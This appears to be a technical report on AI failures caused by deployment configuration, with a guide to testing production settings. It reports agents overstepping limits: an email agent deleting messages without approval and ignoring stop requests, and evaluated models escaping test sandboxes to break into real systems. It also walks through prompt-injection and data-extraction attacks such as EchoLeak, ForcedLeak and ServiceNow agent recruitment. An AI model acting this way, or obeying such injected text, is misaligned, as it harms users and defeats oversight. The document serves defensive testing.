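On July 8, 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised a few days later in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

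According to the statement, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 changed code "upstream" of the bot and restored deprecated instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. xAI says it experimented with the instructions and found three lines responsible. One told Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending "politically correct" people. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. In xAI's account, these lines made Grok echo extremist views from a thread when it should have refused. The company removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt on GitHub.

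Outsiders could check some of xAI's account. The posts were public, and the timing roughly fits, because 16 hours after 11 p.m. Pacific is 6 p.m. in New York, and Engadget reports that Grok's replies stopped that evening. But nobody outside xAI can confirm that the live bot uses the published prompt or that the model receives no other instructions. xAI says the trouble came from instructions added through a path nobody was monitoring, so publishing the prompt gives little assurance that it won't happen again.

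The rest of the account depends on xAI's word, because the company released neither the old code nor any results from its experiments. Elon Musk, who owns the company, said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", but Engadget notes that some of the Nazi references appeared without any prompting, which is harder to explain as compliance with users.

The three lines also contain no reference to Jews or Hitler. A different model given the same lines might only have been rude, so the model probably contributed a good deal to the behaviour. Other researchers could test this by giving the lines and the original posts to several models. xAI may be right about what set off the behaviour on July 7, but its explanation leaves out why this model responded to those instructions as it did.

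The incident is hard to classify as one kind of failure because some people got extremist replies without looking for them, while others could steer Grok towards them on purpose.

### A deleted inbox

Summer Yue works on AI alignment at Meta. In February 2026, she connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can operate a user's accounts. She asked it to suggest what to delete or archive and to do nothing until she told it to. The agent started deleting messages in bulk anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

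The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. According to her explanation, which Willison (2026) reproduces, her real inbox was so big that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her original instruction. The screenshot she posted of the conversation supports her account of the deletions and her attempts to stop them, but it doesn't show what the compaction summary left out. Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment, described earlier, makes her explanation plausible.

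Between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m., Yue sent three messages telling the agent to stop, but it carried on. The loss of an earlier instruction can't explain why these new messages had no effect. The software may have held them back until the current task had finished, but no one has shown that.

The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* also reports that the agent said afterwards that it remembered the rule and had violated it. If that is true, the rule survived compaction. But the agent's statement is weak evidence, because Yue had just told it what it had done, and models are unreliable when they explain their own earlier actions. The agent may also have found the rule in a stored copy of the conversation.

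The story became more definite, or at least more varied, as others repeated it. Goldman (2026) wrote in Fortune that the agents had deleted her entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* put the number of deleted emails in the hundreds. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that the agent "reportedly tried" to delete emails. In the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary states the deletion and the malfunction as facts. All of these accounts are based on one person's posts, so anyone counting incident database entries could easily mistake them for separate evidence.

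Yue tested the right agent with the right instruction, but on too few emails. If her explanation is correct, the fault was in the compaction settings, and only a test on a mailbox of realistic size could have revealed it. The agent responded by writing a rule into its memory that it must show a plan and get approval first, but a model can lose or ignore that rule just as it did the original instruction. Denying the agent permission to delete anything would have been much safer.

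### Outsiders' text and permitted addresses

Two of the faults that security researchers disclosed in 2025 have almost the same structure. Text from a stranger reached a company's assistant, the assistant put private data into a web address, and the user's browser contacted that address automatically. An attacker could use these faults deliberately, whereas the failures with Claude Code and Yue's inbox happened without an attacker.

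Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes an attack that his team at the security company Aim built against Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers employees' questions by retrieving their emails, files and chats. The attacker only had to send the victim an email. The attack took effect when the victim asked Copilot an ordinary question that caused it to retrieve the email, even if the victim had never opened the message or clicked on anything.

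Microsoft had three defences in the way:

- A classifier looked for prompt injections. It missed the email because the text seemed to address a human reader.
- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it didn't recognise every way of writing a link.
- The page could load images only from an approved list of domains. One of them belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch content from elsewhere on request.

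The underlying setting allowed email from anyone into the same context as internal documents. Reddy and Gujral (2025) argue in *EchoLeak* that Copilot should have kept the two apart. Ravia's team also made the email long and covered many workplace topics in it, so that many different questions would each match some chunk. This raised exposure, in the sense used earlier. Ravia reports that it was enough to get the email retrieved, but gives no success rate for any step.

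Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* blames the default configuration, whereas Ravia writes that, as far as Aim knows, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Both can be true if the faulty settings were Microsoft's own. A customer could have found the problem by testing but couldn't have fixed it, although press reports can leave the impression that customers were at fault.

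Aim told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft changed its servers in May, before the public announcement in June. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it was demonstrated on a real product, and they report no victims. Only Microsoft could have searched the logs. Victims would probably not have come forward, because the email also told Copilot not to mention it.

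Copilot has had at least one similar flaw since. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) is a public record of a critical flaw that let an attacker without an account obtain information. Microsoft had already fixed it and reports no exploitation. The record does not identify the component or setting responsible, so outsiders can learn little from it.

The other disclosure, Noma Labs' *ForcedLeak* (2025), concerns Agentforce, Salesforce's AI agents for sales and customer service. The stranger's text came in through a web form for people interested in a company's products. The form's description field accepted 42,000 characters, leaving plenty of room for an injection. The text stayed in the customer database, and the agent read it when an employee asked it to deal with that enquiry.

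Data could leave through a domain on Salesforce's approved list that Salesforce had allowed to expire. Noma bought it for $5. Someone with no knowledge of AI could have found this fault by checking whether somebody trustworthy still owned every domain on the list. Noma reported the flaw on July 28 and published its findings in late September. SecurityWeek reports that Salesforce recovered the domain, and the company now blocks its agents from sending output to addresses it doesn't trust.

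None of these accounts mentions real exploitation of ForcedLeak. Since the domain was for sale, nobody else was using it to collect data when Noma bought it. Noma still advised companies to search their existing enquiries for suspicious text, which is sensible because a planted instruction can take effect months later.

Noma's demonstration made the attack fairly easy, because the employee asked the agent to answer the questions in the enquiry and the attacker had written the injection as a list of questions. The agent was therefore partly following the employee's instructions. The attack might have worked less often with a more guarded request, though Noma gives no success rate. Noma considers the employee's request normal, and it may be.

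In both cases the model followed text that it should have treated as information. Neither company's published fix changed the model. That was probably right in the short run, since a company can take a domain off a list in minutes, but anyone who finds another permitted route out can try the same kind of injection again.

### Agents that recruit other agents

Many companies use ServiceNow's software to handle support tickets. Its Now Assist feature adds AI agents that can ask each other for help. In November 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported that Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, had shown that an attacker could use a harmless agent to recruit a more powerful one.

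Three defaults made this possible. The available language models supported this kind of cooperation. Agents that a company deployed to the same chat channel automatically joined one team. And each published agent was "discoverable", meaning others on its team could find it and give it work.

Costello created an account that could file tickets but couldn't read other people's, and used it to file a ticket containing a prompt injection. An administrator then asked an agent to categorise the ticket. That agent passed part of the job to a record-management agent, which copied the text of a confidential ticket into Costello's ticket, where the account could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to email data out and to give an attacker's account administrator rights.

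The access checks passed because the agents ran with the administrator's permissions, and the administrator was allowed to read the confidential ticket and edit the other one. The system checked the rights of the person who had started the conversation, but the instruction came from whoever wrote the ticket. Acme could have the same problem if its staff use an assistant to sort tickets, even if every permission in the database is correct.

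ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. It did not issue a patch, so protection depends on each customer. AppOmni recommends requiring a person's approval before an agent changes records or sends email, and putting agents into small teams that each do one job. It also warns against turning on a setting, off by default, that overrides the approval requirement.

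The attack depended on the model as well as the configuration, because the first agent had to follow instructions in a ticket. It also works only if the powerful tools can run without approval, so the three defaults weren't sufficient on their own. Costello understates the model's part when he attributes the attack entirely to configuration in his own article, and he told The Hacker News that the discovery "isn't a bug in the AI". He gives no success rate and reports no exploitation.

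Some press coverage misdescribed the attack, which matters for choosing a fix. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* describes malicious agents recruiting more privileged ones. In Costello's test, the agents were ServiceNow's standard ones and only the ticket was malicious, so vetting agents before installing them would not have helped.

### An assistant that refused 129 times

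*I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes a customer-support assistant that the security company Quarkslab attacked at a client's request. The assistant wasn't in production yet, but Quarkslab tested something close to the finished application and found a fault that real customers could have triggered.

The testers made more than 200 attempts. The first 129 asked the assistant about itself in various ways, and it refused or gave nothing away every time. Anyone who had stopped there would have reported that the assistant was secure. The testers then asked for its answers in a different output format, and the second such attempt, number 131, revealed internal data. They eventually obtained the names of the assistant's agents, its tool calls, the output of its safety classifier and procedures written for support staff, but never the system prompt.

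The developers had relied on an instruction in the system prompt that made the assistant turn away questions about itself. The application returned the model's answers without checking them, so the fault could be in the missing output check, in the model, or in both. Quarkslab never learned which model the client used. El Yadini reproduced the leak in a mock application with GPT-4.1 mini, but says this only shows how the leak works, not how often it would succeed against the real target.

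He concludes that filtering the output is the only reliable fix. A filter would help, but if customers aren't allowed to read the staff's procedures, applying access rules before the search would keep those documents from reaching the model. An output filter has to recognise every form the information might take, and Microsoft's link filter shows how that can fail. Some assistants need internal procedures to do their job, so they need the filter as well.

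Quarkslab found the leak before launch, so no customers were harmed. The client is anonymous, so outsiders cannot confirm the details or learn whether it made the fix.

### Who publishes, and whom they blame

These cases are not a representative sample. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports on a study of US users' complaints about well-known AI products by Ookla, a company that tracks internet services. Ookla counted a day as bad for a service if it got more than 10 times its usual number of complaints. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot had 51 bad days between them in the first three months of 2026, up from 6 a year earlier. Claude had 39 of the 51.

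Public explanations as detailed as Anthropic's are much rarer than that. The comparison is loose, because many of those days were presumably plain outages, and a model can give worse answers for weeks without causing a spike in complaints. Still, it suggests that much goes unexplained. Half of the faults discussed here are Anthropic's because it published two long accounts, and it wrote in the first that it doesn't usually share so much detail. Companies that don't disclose their configuration faults are missing from a collection like this.

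Researchers' disclosures are selective in another way. They concentrate on famous products and seldom report failed attacks. Case reports also leave out faults that model developers catch before release, so it is unsafe to conclude from these reports that testing the model rarely works.

Companies also have reasons to prefer blaming some causes over others. A server fault sounds temporary, and once it is fixed, customers can trust the product again. A flaw in the model is worse news because it may affect every customer and take much longer to correct. Blaming infrastructure can also counter the suspicion that the company was saving money. Early in its 2025 account, Anthropic states that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. An outsider using the audit methods described earlier could have detected that the answers had changed, but not why.

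Some details make Anthropic's account more credible. It admitted that its tests had missed the faults and that it had deliberately lowered the reasoning default, both of which reflect badly on it. It also sent an example of the compiler bug to the engineers who had developed the faulty method, and they could have contradicted its account. xAI's statement contains little that anyone else could have disputed, apart from the timing.

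Yue blamed herself for a "rookie mistake", but the software was also at fault. Fortune (2026) points out that the first sentence on OpenClaw's website promises to clear your inbox.

The security companies have the opposite incentive to the operators, since they benefit if a flaw looks serious and existing protections look inadequate. AppOmni's article promotes a product that monitors agents, and Ravia's promotes Aim's guardrails. Their demonstrations are more reliable than their claims about severity, since Microsoft and Salesforce issued fixes and, according to AppOmni, ServiceNow confirmed how its agents behaved. Claims that nobody exploited a flaw also deserve some caution, because they usually come from the company that an attack would embarrass.

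### The cases compared

In the last column of the table, a weights-only test is one the developer runs on the model with its own standard prompt and servers, without the application's settings. "Partly" means that such a test could have shown that the model would follow hostile or inflammatory text, but not how this caused harm in the application.

| Case | Setting at fault | Trigger | Kind of failure | Would a weights-only test have caught it? |
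|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, 2025: routing | Requests sent to servers meant for long contexts | Routing error, made worse by a load-balancing change | Reliability | No |
| Claude, 2025: wrong characters | Misconfigured TPU servers | New deployment | Reliability | No |
| Claude, 2025: compiler | Approximate method for choosing tokens | Removal of a workaround, at certain batch sizes | Reliability | No |
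| Claude Code, 2026: effort | Default reasoning effort | Change from high to medium | Reliability | Yes, if run at both levels |
| Claude Code, 2026: lost reasoning | Deletion of old reasoning | Resuming a session after an hour | Reliability | No |
| Claude Code, 2026: short answers | Word limits in the system prompt | New prompt line | Reliability | No |
| Grok, 2025 | Deprecated instructions, according to xAI | Code update | Both | Partly |
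| Yue's inbox, 2026 | Compaction, according to Yue | Much larger inbox than in the test | Reliability | Probably not |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Outside email in the context, incomplete link filter, permissive domain list | Ordinary question after an attacker's email | Security | Partly |
| ForcedLeak, 2025 | Expired domain on the approved list | Employee's request about a planted enquiry | Security | Partly |
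| ServiceNow, 2025 | Agents grouped and discoverable by default, tools running without approval | Administrator's request about a planted ticket | Security | Partly |
| Quarkslab's client, 2026 (before launch) | No check on the assistant's output | Request for a different output format | Security | Partly |

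## How to run a test suite against the production configuration

In most of those cases, only a test run with the settings deployed to customers could have found the whole fault. Ordinary software has the same problem, and one solution is to run a team's existing tests with the production settings.

### The software precedent: ctests

Software tests usually run with default settings or with values that the test's author picked. In Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures*, the alternative is a *ctest*, an existing test that reads its settings from the production configuration or from a change that someone is about to deploy. The researchers generated 7,974 ctests from the test suites of five open-source cloud systems, mostly automatically:

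1. Alter the function through which the software reads its settings, so that the tests receive production values.
2. Run each test and log which settings it reads.
3. Drop any setting that the test sets for itself, and any for which the test fails on other valid values. The ctest can check the settings that remain.

If *D* is the set of settings that a change alters, and $P_t$ is the set that ctest *t* can check, the ctest has to run when the two overlap:

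$$D \cap P_t \neq \varnothing$$

In one of the real failures, an operator switched on an authorisation check in Hadoop, a system for storing and processing large datasets. This made the program run code that contained an old bug, and a later operation failed. The ctest found the bug because it ran that code. Checking the value alone would have found nothing, since "on" is a valid value.

Sun and colleagues collected 64 real failures caused by configuration changes. The ctests as generated caught 51, and they caught 62 after the researchers improved 11 ctests by hand. The figure of 51 is a better guide to what a team could expect, because the researchers already knew which setting had caused each failure. The better of two existing checkers would have caught at most 41.

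The ctests also missed 300 of 1,055 errors that the researchers deliberately inserted. In three-quarters of the misses, the tests either did not trigger the error's effect or did not check for it. Sun and colleagues report no false alarms on 92 configuration files from public software packages, but they did not count 76 of the 85 failing values that were correct in the packages they came from. Those values failed because the researchers' server lacked a file or network address, or because the tests belonged to a newer version of the software.

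Part of Acme's application is ordinary code, including its access filter, fallback list and approved web addresses. Acme can test these parts in the same way. It needs to change the method for anything that depends on the model's output.

A ctest passes or fails, and Sun and colleagues assumed that most tests give the same result every time. Acme's assistant may obey a poisoned ticket in some runs and not in others, so Acme has to repeat the test and compare the failure rate with a limit. The next section covers how many repetitions it needs.

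AI failures are also less likely to raise an error. The ctests caught 62 failures, 58 of them because the program raised an error. An assistant that has lost its refund rule raises no error and answers politely, so Acme has to write a specific check for each kind of failure it wants to find.

The rule for choosing which tests to run is also less useful in an AI application, because almost any setting can change the text the model reads, and therefore any answer it gives. Acme can safely skip only the tests of components that the change can't affect, such as the login page.

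### Record the live configuration

Before testing anything, Acme needs to write down what is running. A *manifest* is a versioned file that lists the settings in use at a given time. Acme's should include at least these fields:

| Part | What to record |
|---|---|
| Application | Code version, feature switches and experiments, including internal ones |
| Models | Exact model and version on every route, with the host and region |
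| Router and fallbacks | Mode, thresholds, pool of models, and which errors move a request to which model |
| Prompts | Full text of the system prompt and templates |
| Retrieval | Index version, embedding model, chunk size and overlap, search method, number of candidates, reranker, top-k, score threshold |
| Access | The access rules, and whether they apply before or after the search |
| Context | Token limit, truncation rule, compaction threshold, summariser and its prompt, summary length, pinned rules |
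| Serving | Temperature, reasoning effort, quantisation, chat template, who shares the cache |
| Filters | Versions and thresholds of input and output filters, approved web addresses |
| Tools and permissions | Tool descriptions, server addresses, the account each tool runs under, refund limits, approval rules |

The manifest's values should come from the running application, not from the files meant to control it. According to xAI, Grok's old instructions returned through a path nobody was monitoring, and a manifest copied from the intended prompt would have left them out. Each time Acme's application sends a system prompt, it could log a hash of the prompt, which is a short code computed from the text. In practice, the hash changes whenever the text does.

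Acme won't be able to fill in every field of the manifest for a model it rents. If the host doesn't disclose a setting such as quantisation, Acme should write "unknown", because later readers would take a guess for a fact. Acme should also read the live values again when the tests finish, because if the router's pool changed during the run, the results come from a mixture of two configurations.

A complete manifest would help an attacker, since it lists the refund limits and the weakest fallback model. Acme should restrict access to it and leave out passwords and keys.

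### Choose where to run

There are four places to run the tests, and each can miss faults that another would find.

| Where | Good for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Replica: a separate copy of the application | Dangerous attacks, simulated outages, poisoned shared documents | Faults that depend on real load or data, or on a setting nobody copied |
| Copied traffic: real requests also sent to a new version, whose answers customers never see | The variety of ordinary requests | Most attacks, and anything after the first reply, because the customer is responding to the old version |
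| Canary release | Real conversations and real load | Rare failures, and attacks nobody happens to try during the release |
| Live system, through test accounts | The real router, caches and servers | Attacks too dangerous to run there, and anything the application does differently for test accounts |

Testing a replica can reveal serious faults. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, spent two weeks using several models to look for misconfigurations in a staging version of their own research platform. They found one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

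But a replica is useful only as far as it matches production, and the two can easily differ, as they did when 76 correct values failed on Sun and colleagues' server. A difference can also hide a fault, as the internal experiment at Anthropic hid the Claude Code bug.

It is sensible to run the whole suite on a replica and repeat a harmless part of it on the live system, through the chat window that customers use. If the same test gives clearly different rates on the two systems, Acme should find out why before trusting the results of tests run only on the replica.

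### Use test accounts, planted documents and contained tools

Acme needs test accounts for two unrelated customers and one staff member. With two customer accounts, a tester can check whether one customer can read the other's invoices or affect the other's answers. The staff account is needed because an injection may have no effect under the account of the customer who wrote it but succeed when an employee opens the ticket, as in the ServiceNow case.

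Each planted document should contain a distinctive but natural detail, such as a refund period of 97 days. The tester can then search the logs for "97 days" to see how far the document got. A random string would be easier to find, but it might change how the document ranks.

Poisoned documents in the live index can mislead real customers. Acme can restrict them to test accounts, but then it can't test what happens when someone poisons a page that everyone may read. That test belongs on the replica, with an index about as large as the real one. In a small index, a planted document competes with few others for retrieval, so it will look more dangerous than it is.

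The tools should accept the same calls as in production, but their effects should stay within the test environment. For example, many payment companies offer a test mode that processes a refund without moving money. If the tool instead returned "disabled for testing", the assistant might change its behaviour, and the test would no longer reflect how it behaves in production.

### When the test set-up is at fault

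A mistake in the set-up can change what a test measures or let the test harm outsiders. Three cases from 2026 involved agents far more capable than a billing assistant, but some of the mistakes were simple, and Acme could make them too.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network in every completed run. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a misconfiguration gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, but no login details, so they began roughly where an attacker with a foothold would. The result is still strong evidence of what the models can do inside a network, but it doesn't show how often they would get in from outside. AISI disclosed the error and plans to test the two starting points separately.

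To measure the models' underlying ability, AISI had also switched off their safeguards against misuse for hacking, and it warned that the results don't reflect public use. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, adds that AISI tested a pre-release version of the newer model, which is another difference from the deployed product. If Acme tests with a filter off, its report needs to say so just as clearly.

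The second case caused real damage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes cybersecurity evaluations the company ran in July with reduced safeguards. The models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. One route out was a shared internal service that the test machines needed and that was connected to the internet. A test environment therefore includes every service it can reach, even one that someone else in the company runs.

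OpenAI also found that the models rarely gave up. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. A team that uses an AI agent as an automated attacker should give it a time limit and an acceptable way to report failure. Staff noticed some of the unusual activity in late May, but the people who handled an outage in early July didn't know its significance. Somebody has to be responsible for reading the alerts and stopping the run.

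Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that, on real websites, Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have and worked around restrictions to reach data behind an access token or a fee. US government agencies ran some of the sites. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This makes the tests safer but less like the deployed product, which may have web access.

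About ten weeks earlier, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had described a simpler mistake. The prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines online. Claude got into three organisations' real systems, mostly believing they were part of the exercise. In one evaluation, the invented target company happened to share its name with a real website.

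Anthropic's first search through about 141,000 transcripts also missed a set of runs with internet access. The company found a fourth incident in those runs in August, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Reviewing logs afterwards is therefore a poor substitute for checking the connection before the run.

Intended access can also cause trouble. OpenAI describes two incidents in outside tests of its models. In one, AISI had allowed internet access so that the agents could work like real attackers, and in the other, a misconfiguration had left a supposedly isolated environment online. After its incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI has resumed most of its evaluation work after restricting internet access, monitoring runs in real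 time and reassessing how it designs them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them before they run, ends the task and alerts a person.

Acme can do a basic version of this with little effort. Before each run, a script on the test machine should try to reach the real payment system and an outside website, and the run should start only if both attempts fail. On the live system, where the real tools are connected, the test accounts should have a refund limit of zero. Invented customers should have email addresses at example.com or another domain reserved for such purposes, so that a stray message can't reach a real person.

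### Cover long sessions and every route

Acme's test sessions should be as long as real ones and full of realistic material, such as invoices and old tickets, because a short conversation never triggers compaction. In Wang and colleagues' compaction experiments, summaries of short histories kept far more of the instructions, so lowering the threshold to trigger compaction sooner would probably make the application look safer than it is.

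Some sessions should go through compaction at least twice, because a rule can survive the first summary and disappear from the second. At least one session should sit idle for more than an hour before resuming, since the Claude Code bug appeared only in that situation.

The tester should then attack every model in the manifest's pool directly. This shows how each model responds but not whether the system switches between them correctly, so the tester also has to trigger each fallback. An overlong message will trigger one, and a request that the moderation filter rejects will trigger another. To imitate an outage, the tester can block the replica's connection to the main model. The log should show which model produced each answer. If a fallback model never appears in the log, the suite hasn't tested that route, even if every test passed.

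### Check each layer separately

A single pass or fail at the end doesn't show where an attack stopped. For each run, Acme should keep:

- the search results, with each document's identifier and rank
- the exact text sent to the model, after any truncation or compaction
- the answer, both before and after the output filter
- every tool call the model attempted, with its arguments, and whether the software carried it out

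These records extend the earlier formula for exposure and susceptibility. For a poisoned ticket that asks for a refund,

$$P(\text{refund}) = P(\text{found}) \times P(\text{read} \mid \text{found}) \times P(\text{attempted} \mid \text{read}) \times P(\text{paid} \mid \text{attempted})$$

Suppose Acme runs the attack 200 times. The search finds the ticket in 160 runs, and the reranker passes it to the model in 100 of those. The model attempts a refund in 20 of those 100, and a check in ordinary code rejects all 20. The attack's success rate is 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.2 × 0 = 0.

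The model tried to pay the attacker in a fifth of the runs where it read the ticket, but a tester who looked only at the payment log would record a perfect score. If someone later loosens the code check, attempts like these will start to succeed.

The model's written answer needs its own score, because a misstated refund policy can mislead a customer even if the model never calls a tool. Ordinary code can judge a tool call from its arguments, but judging the answer usually takes an LLM. People should check a sample of the LLM's decisions, given how much the choice of scoring method changed Dahal and Xiong's results on poisoned passages.

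### Rerun, block and roll back

When Acme edits a prompt, a threshold or a permission, the edit creates a new version of the manifest and can start the tests automatically. The release waits for the results. The host may make changes without notice, so Acme also needs to run a small set of tests every day and compare the model names in the responses with the manifest.

Running the full test suite after every edit may not be possible. According to @Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*, staff and automated systems at Meta make several sets of configuration changes per second at peak times. Acme will make far fewer, but it can run the quick checks of ordinary code on every change and reserve the long test sessions for changes that affect what the model reads or is allowed to do.

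If one customer can read another's invoice even once, the release should stop. For attacks measured by success rate, Acme should set the limit in advance and run the same attacks on the current configuration for comparison. Otherwise, people under pressure to release will be tempted to accept whatever rate they get.

If a fault appears after release, Acme can restore the previous manifest, but that doesn't undo everything. Turning compaction off won't bring back a rule that is already missing from an open session, so Acme would have to insert the rule again or end the session. The host may also have withdrawn the old model. The old configuration can have faults too, so Acme should run the quick checks on it.

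### A worked example

Suppose Acme raises top-k from 3 to 10 to make its assistant's answers more complete. In the same release, it turns on compaction at 50,000 tokens, because long conversations have been ending abruptly. As before, the $50 approval rule exists only as a note in the conversation. The following tests should run on every route:

- Permission tests with two customer accounts. Seven more chunks per search give a faulty filter more chances to leak something.
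- Poisoning tests with 1, 3 and 10 planted tickets. A ticket that ranks seventh never reached the model before, and now it will.
- A test of whether the largest ordinary request still fits in the smallest context window in the router's pool.
- Tests of the approval rule after one compaction and after two, with and without a ticket that tells the summariser to leave the rule out.
- Ordinary billing questions, to check that the answers have improved. If they haven't, Acme has no reason to accept any extra risk.

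Acme should test the two changes separately as well as together, because one affects the other. Suppose the system prompt and tool descriptions take up 4,000 tokens, each exchange adds 600 tokens of conversation, and the application keeps every 800-token chunk it retrieves in the history. With a top-k of 3, each exchange adds 3 × 800 + 600 = 3,000 tokens, and the session passes 50,000 tokens at the sixteenth exchange. With a top-k of 10, each exchange adds 8,600 tokens, and the session passes 50,000 at the sixth.

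Now suppose that the test session has ten exchanges and that the customer asks for an $80 refund in the last one. Acme runs it 100 times under each of the four combinations, with these invented results:

| Top-k | Compaction | Runs with a compaction | Runs where the rule was missing | Runs with an unapproved refund attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | On | 0 | 0 | 0 |
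| 10 | On | 100 | 20 | 8 |

Two teams that tested one change each would both have reported that it was safe.

The record of one failed run shows that the search found the right help pages and that no planted ticket was involved. The summary written at the sixth exchange left out the approval rule. At the tenth, the assistant called the refund tool, and the payment company's test mode accepted the call. The fault was in the context settings, so a better reranker or input filter wouldn't have helped.

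Acme blocks the release. Returning to a top-k of 3 would make this test pass, but customers who reach the sixteenth exchange would still encounter the fault. A better fix is to make the refund tool reject any amount above $50 that has no recorded approval. Acme should also pin the rule so that the assistant doesn't promise a refund that the tool will reject. It then reruns the tests and adds a session of 20 exchanges.

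### Open tools

Four widely used open-source tools can test either a whole application or a bare model. A team that follows a quick-start guide and enters only a model's name will test the weights with the tool's own prompt, so the target setting is the first thing to check.

Promptfoo can send tests to any HTTP endpoint or run them through a script the team writes. It includes ready-made attacks that test access control and resistance to indirect prompt injection. It can run automatically whenever someone proposes a change, and it is probably the easiest of the four to use as a release check.

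Garak, a scanner from Nvidia, can send a large collection of known attacks to an application's web interface. Most of these attacks are short, so they will rarely trigger compaction.

Microsoft's PyRIT is better suited to long conversations because it can use a second model to choose each new message based on the last answer. It can also operate a web page through a browser, which lets it test the chat window that customers see.

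Inspect, AISI's evaluation framework, handles repeated runs, isolated test machines and custom scoring well, but a team has to write some code to connect it to a finished application.

By default, these tools send a message and score only the response, so Acme still has to match each test with its own logs of retrieved documents and attempted tool calls. A request identifier recorded in both the test results and the logs is usually enough to do this.

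### Cost, privacy and opaque vendors

Long sessions are the most expensive to run because the application resends the growing history with every message. At an assumed price of $3 per million input tokens, the 400 sessions in the worked example would cost about $400, though caching could reduce this. Acme can afford that for a major release but perhaps not for every prompt edit. Staff time will probably cost more, since somebody has to write the checks and investigate the failures. A suite this large isn't worthwhile for an assistant that only answers questions about opening hours.

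Privacy is a good reason to test with invented customers rather than copied traffic. Real conversations contain personal details, and layer-by-layer logging makes more copies of them. Sending real messages to a candidate model may also pass them to a company that customers have never dealt with. A realistic search index is harder to invent, because the search has to handle Acme's old tickets. Acme can remove names and account numbers from the tickets, but it should check that the cleaned tickets still rank in roughly the same order.

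Testing can also harm live users if it overloads the servers or changes a shared cache or index. Acme should limit the rate of its tests, give the people on duty a way to stop them, and keep attacks on shared data off the live system. Some effects can't be tested safely on the live system, such as what a poisoned public help page would do to real customers, so Acme has to rely on the replica for those.

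Testing is hardest when the vendor doesn't reveal the configuration. A company that buys a finished assistant may be unable to see its prompt, its top-k or the text that reached the model. It can still check the answers and actions, use the audit methods described earlier to detect changes, and ask which configuration the vendor's security tests covered. It should get permission before attacking the service, because the vendor may treat the attacks as abuse and suspend the account. It may also find a fault that only the vendor can fix, as EchoLeak showed. If the vendor won't allow tests or answer questions, the company can still restrict which records the assistant may read and require a person's approval for its actions.

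## How many configurations and trials to test

Acme's worked example needed only four combinations because only two settings changed. Each further setting multiplies that number. Pereira and colleagues needed 432 configurations for seven factors, four with two values and three with three. Testing that many would cost Acme roughly $43,000 at the example's 100 sessions per configuration and about a dollar per session. One more setting with three values would triple the bill, and 30 on–off settings have over a billion combinations. Acme therefore has to choose which configurations to test and how many times to run each one.

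### Covering arrays

A *covering array* is a list of test configurations in which every combination of values of any two settings appears at least once. A three-way array does the same for any three settings.

Two settings with three values each have 3 × 3 = 9 combinations, so an array for Pereira's seven factors needs at least nine runs. Nine are enough:

| Run | Retriever | Top-k | Databases | Question set | Chunk size | Overlap | Generator |
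|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keyword | 2 | One, poisoned | HotpotQA | 768 | 64 | Llama 4 Scout |
| 2 | Keyword | 3 | Two, one poisoned | MS MARCO | 512 | 64 | gpt-oss-120b |
| 3 | Keyword | 5 | Two, both poisoned | HotpotQA | 512 | 100 | gpt-oss-120b |
| 4 | Dense | 2 | Two, one poisoned | MS MARCO | 512 | 100 | Llama 4 Scout |
| 5 | Dense | 3 | Two, both poisoned | HotpotQA | 768 | 100 | Llama 4 Scout |
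| 6 | Dense | 5 | One, poisoned | MS MARCO | 768 | 64 | gpt-oss-120b |
| 7 | Graph | 2 | Two, both poisoned | MS MARCO | 768 | 64 | gpt-oss-120b |
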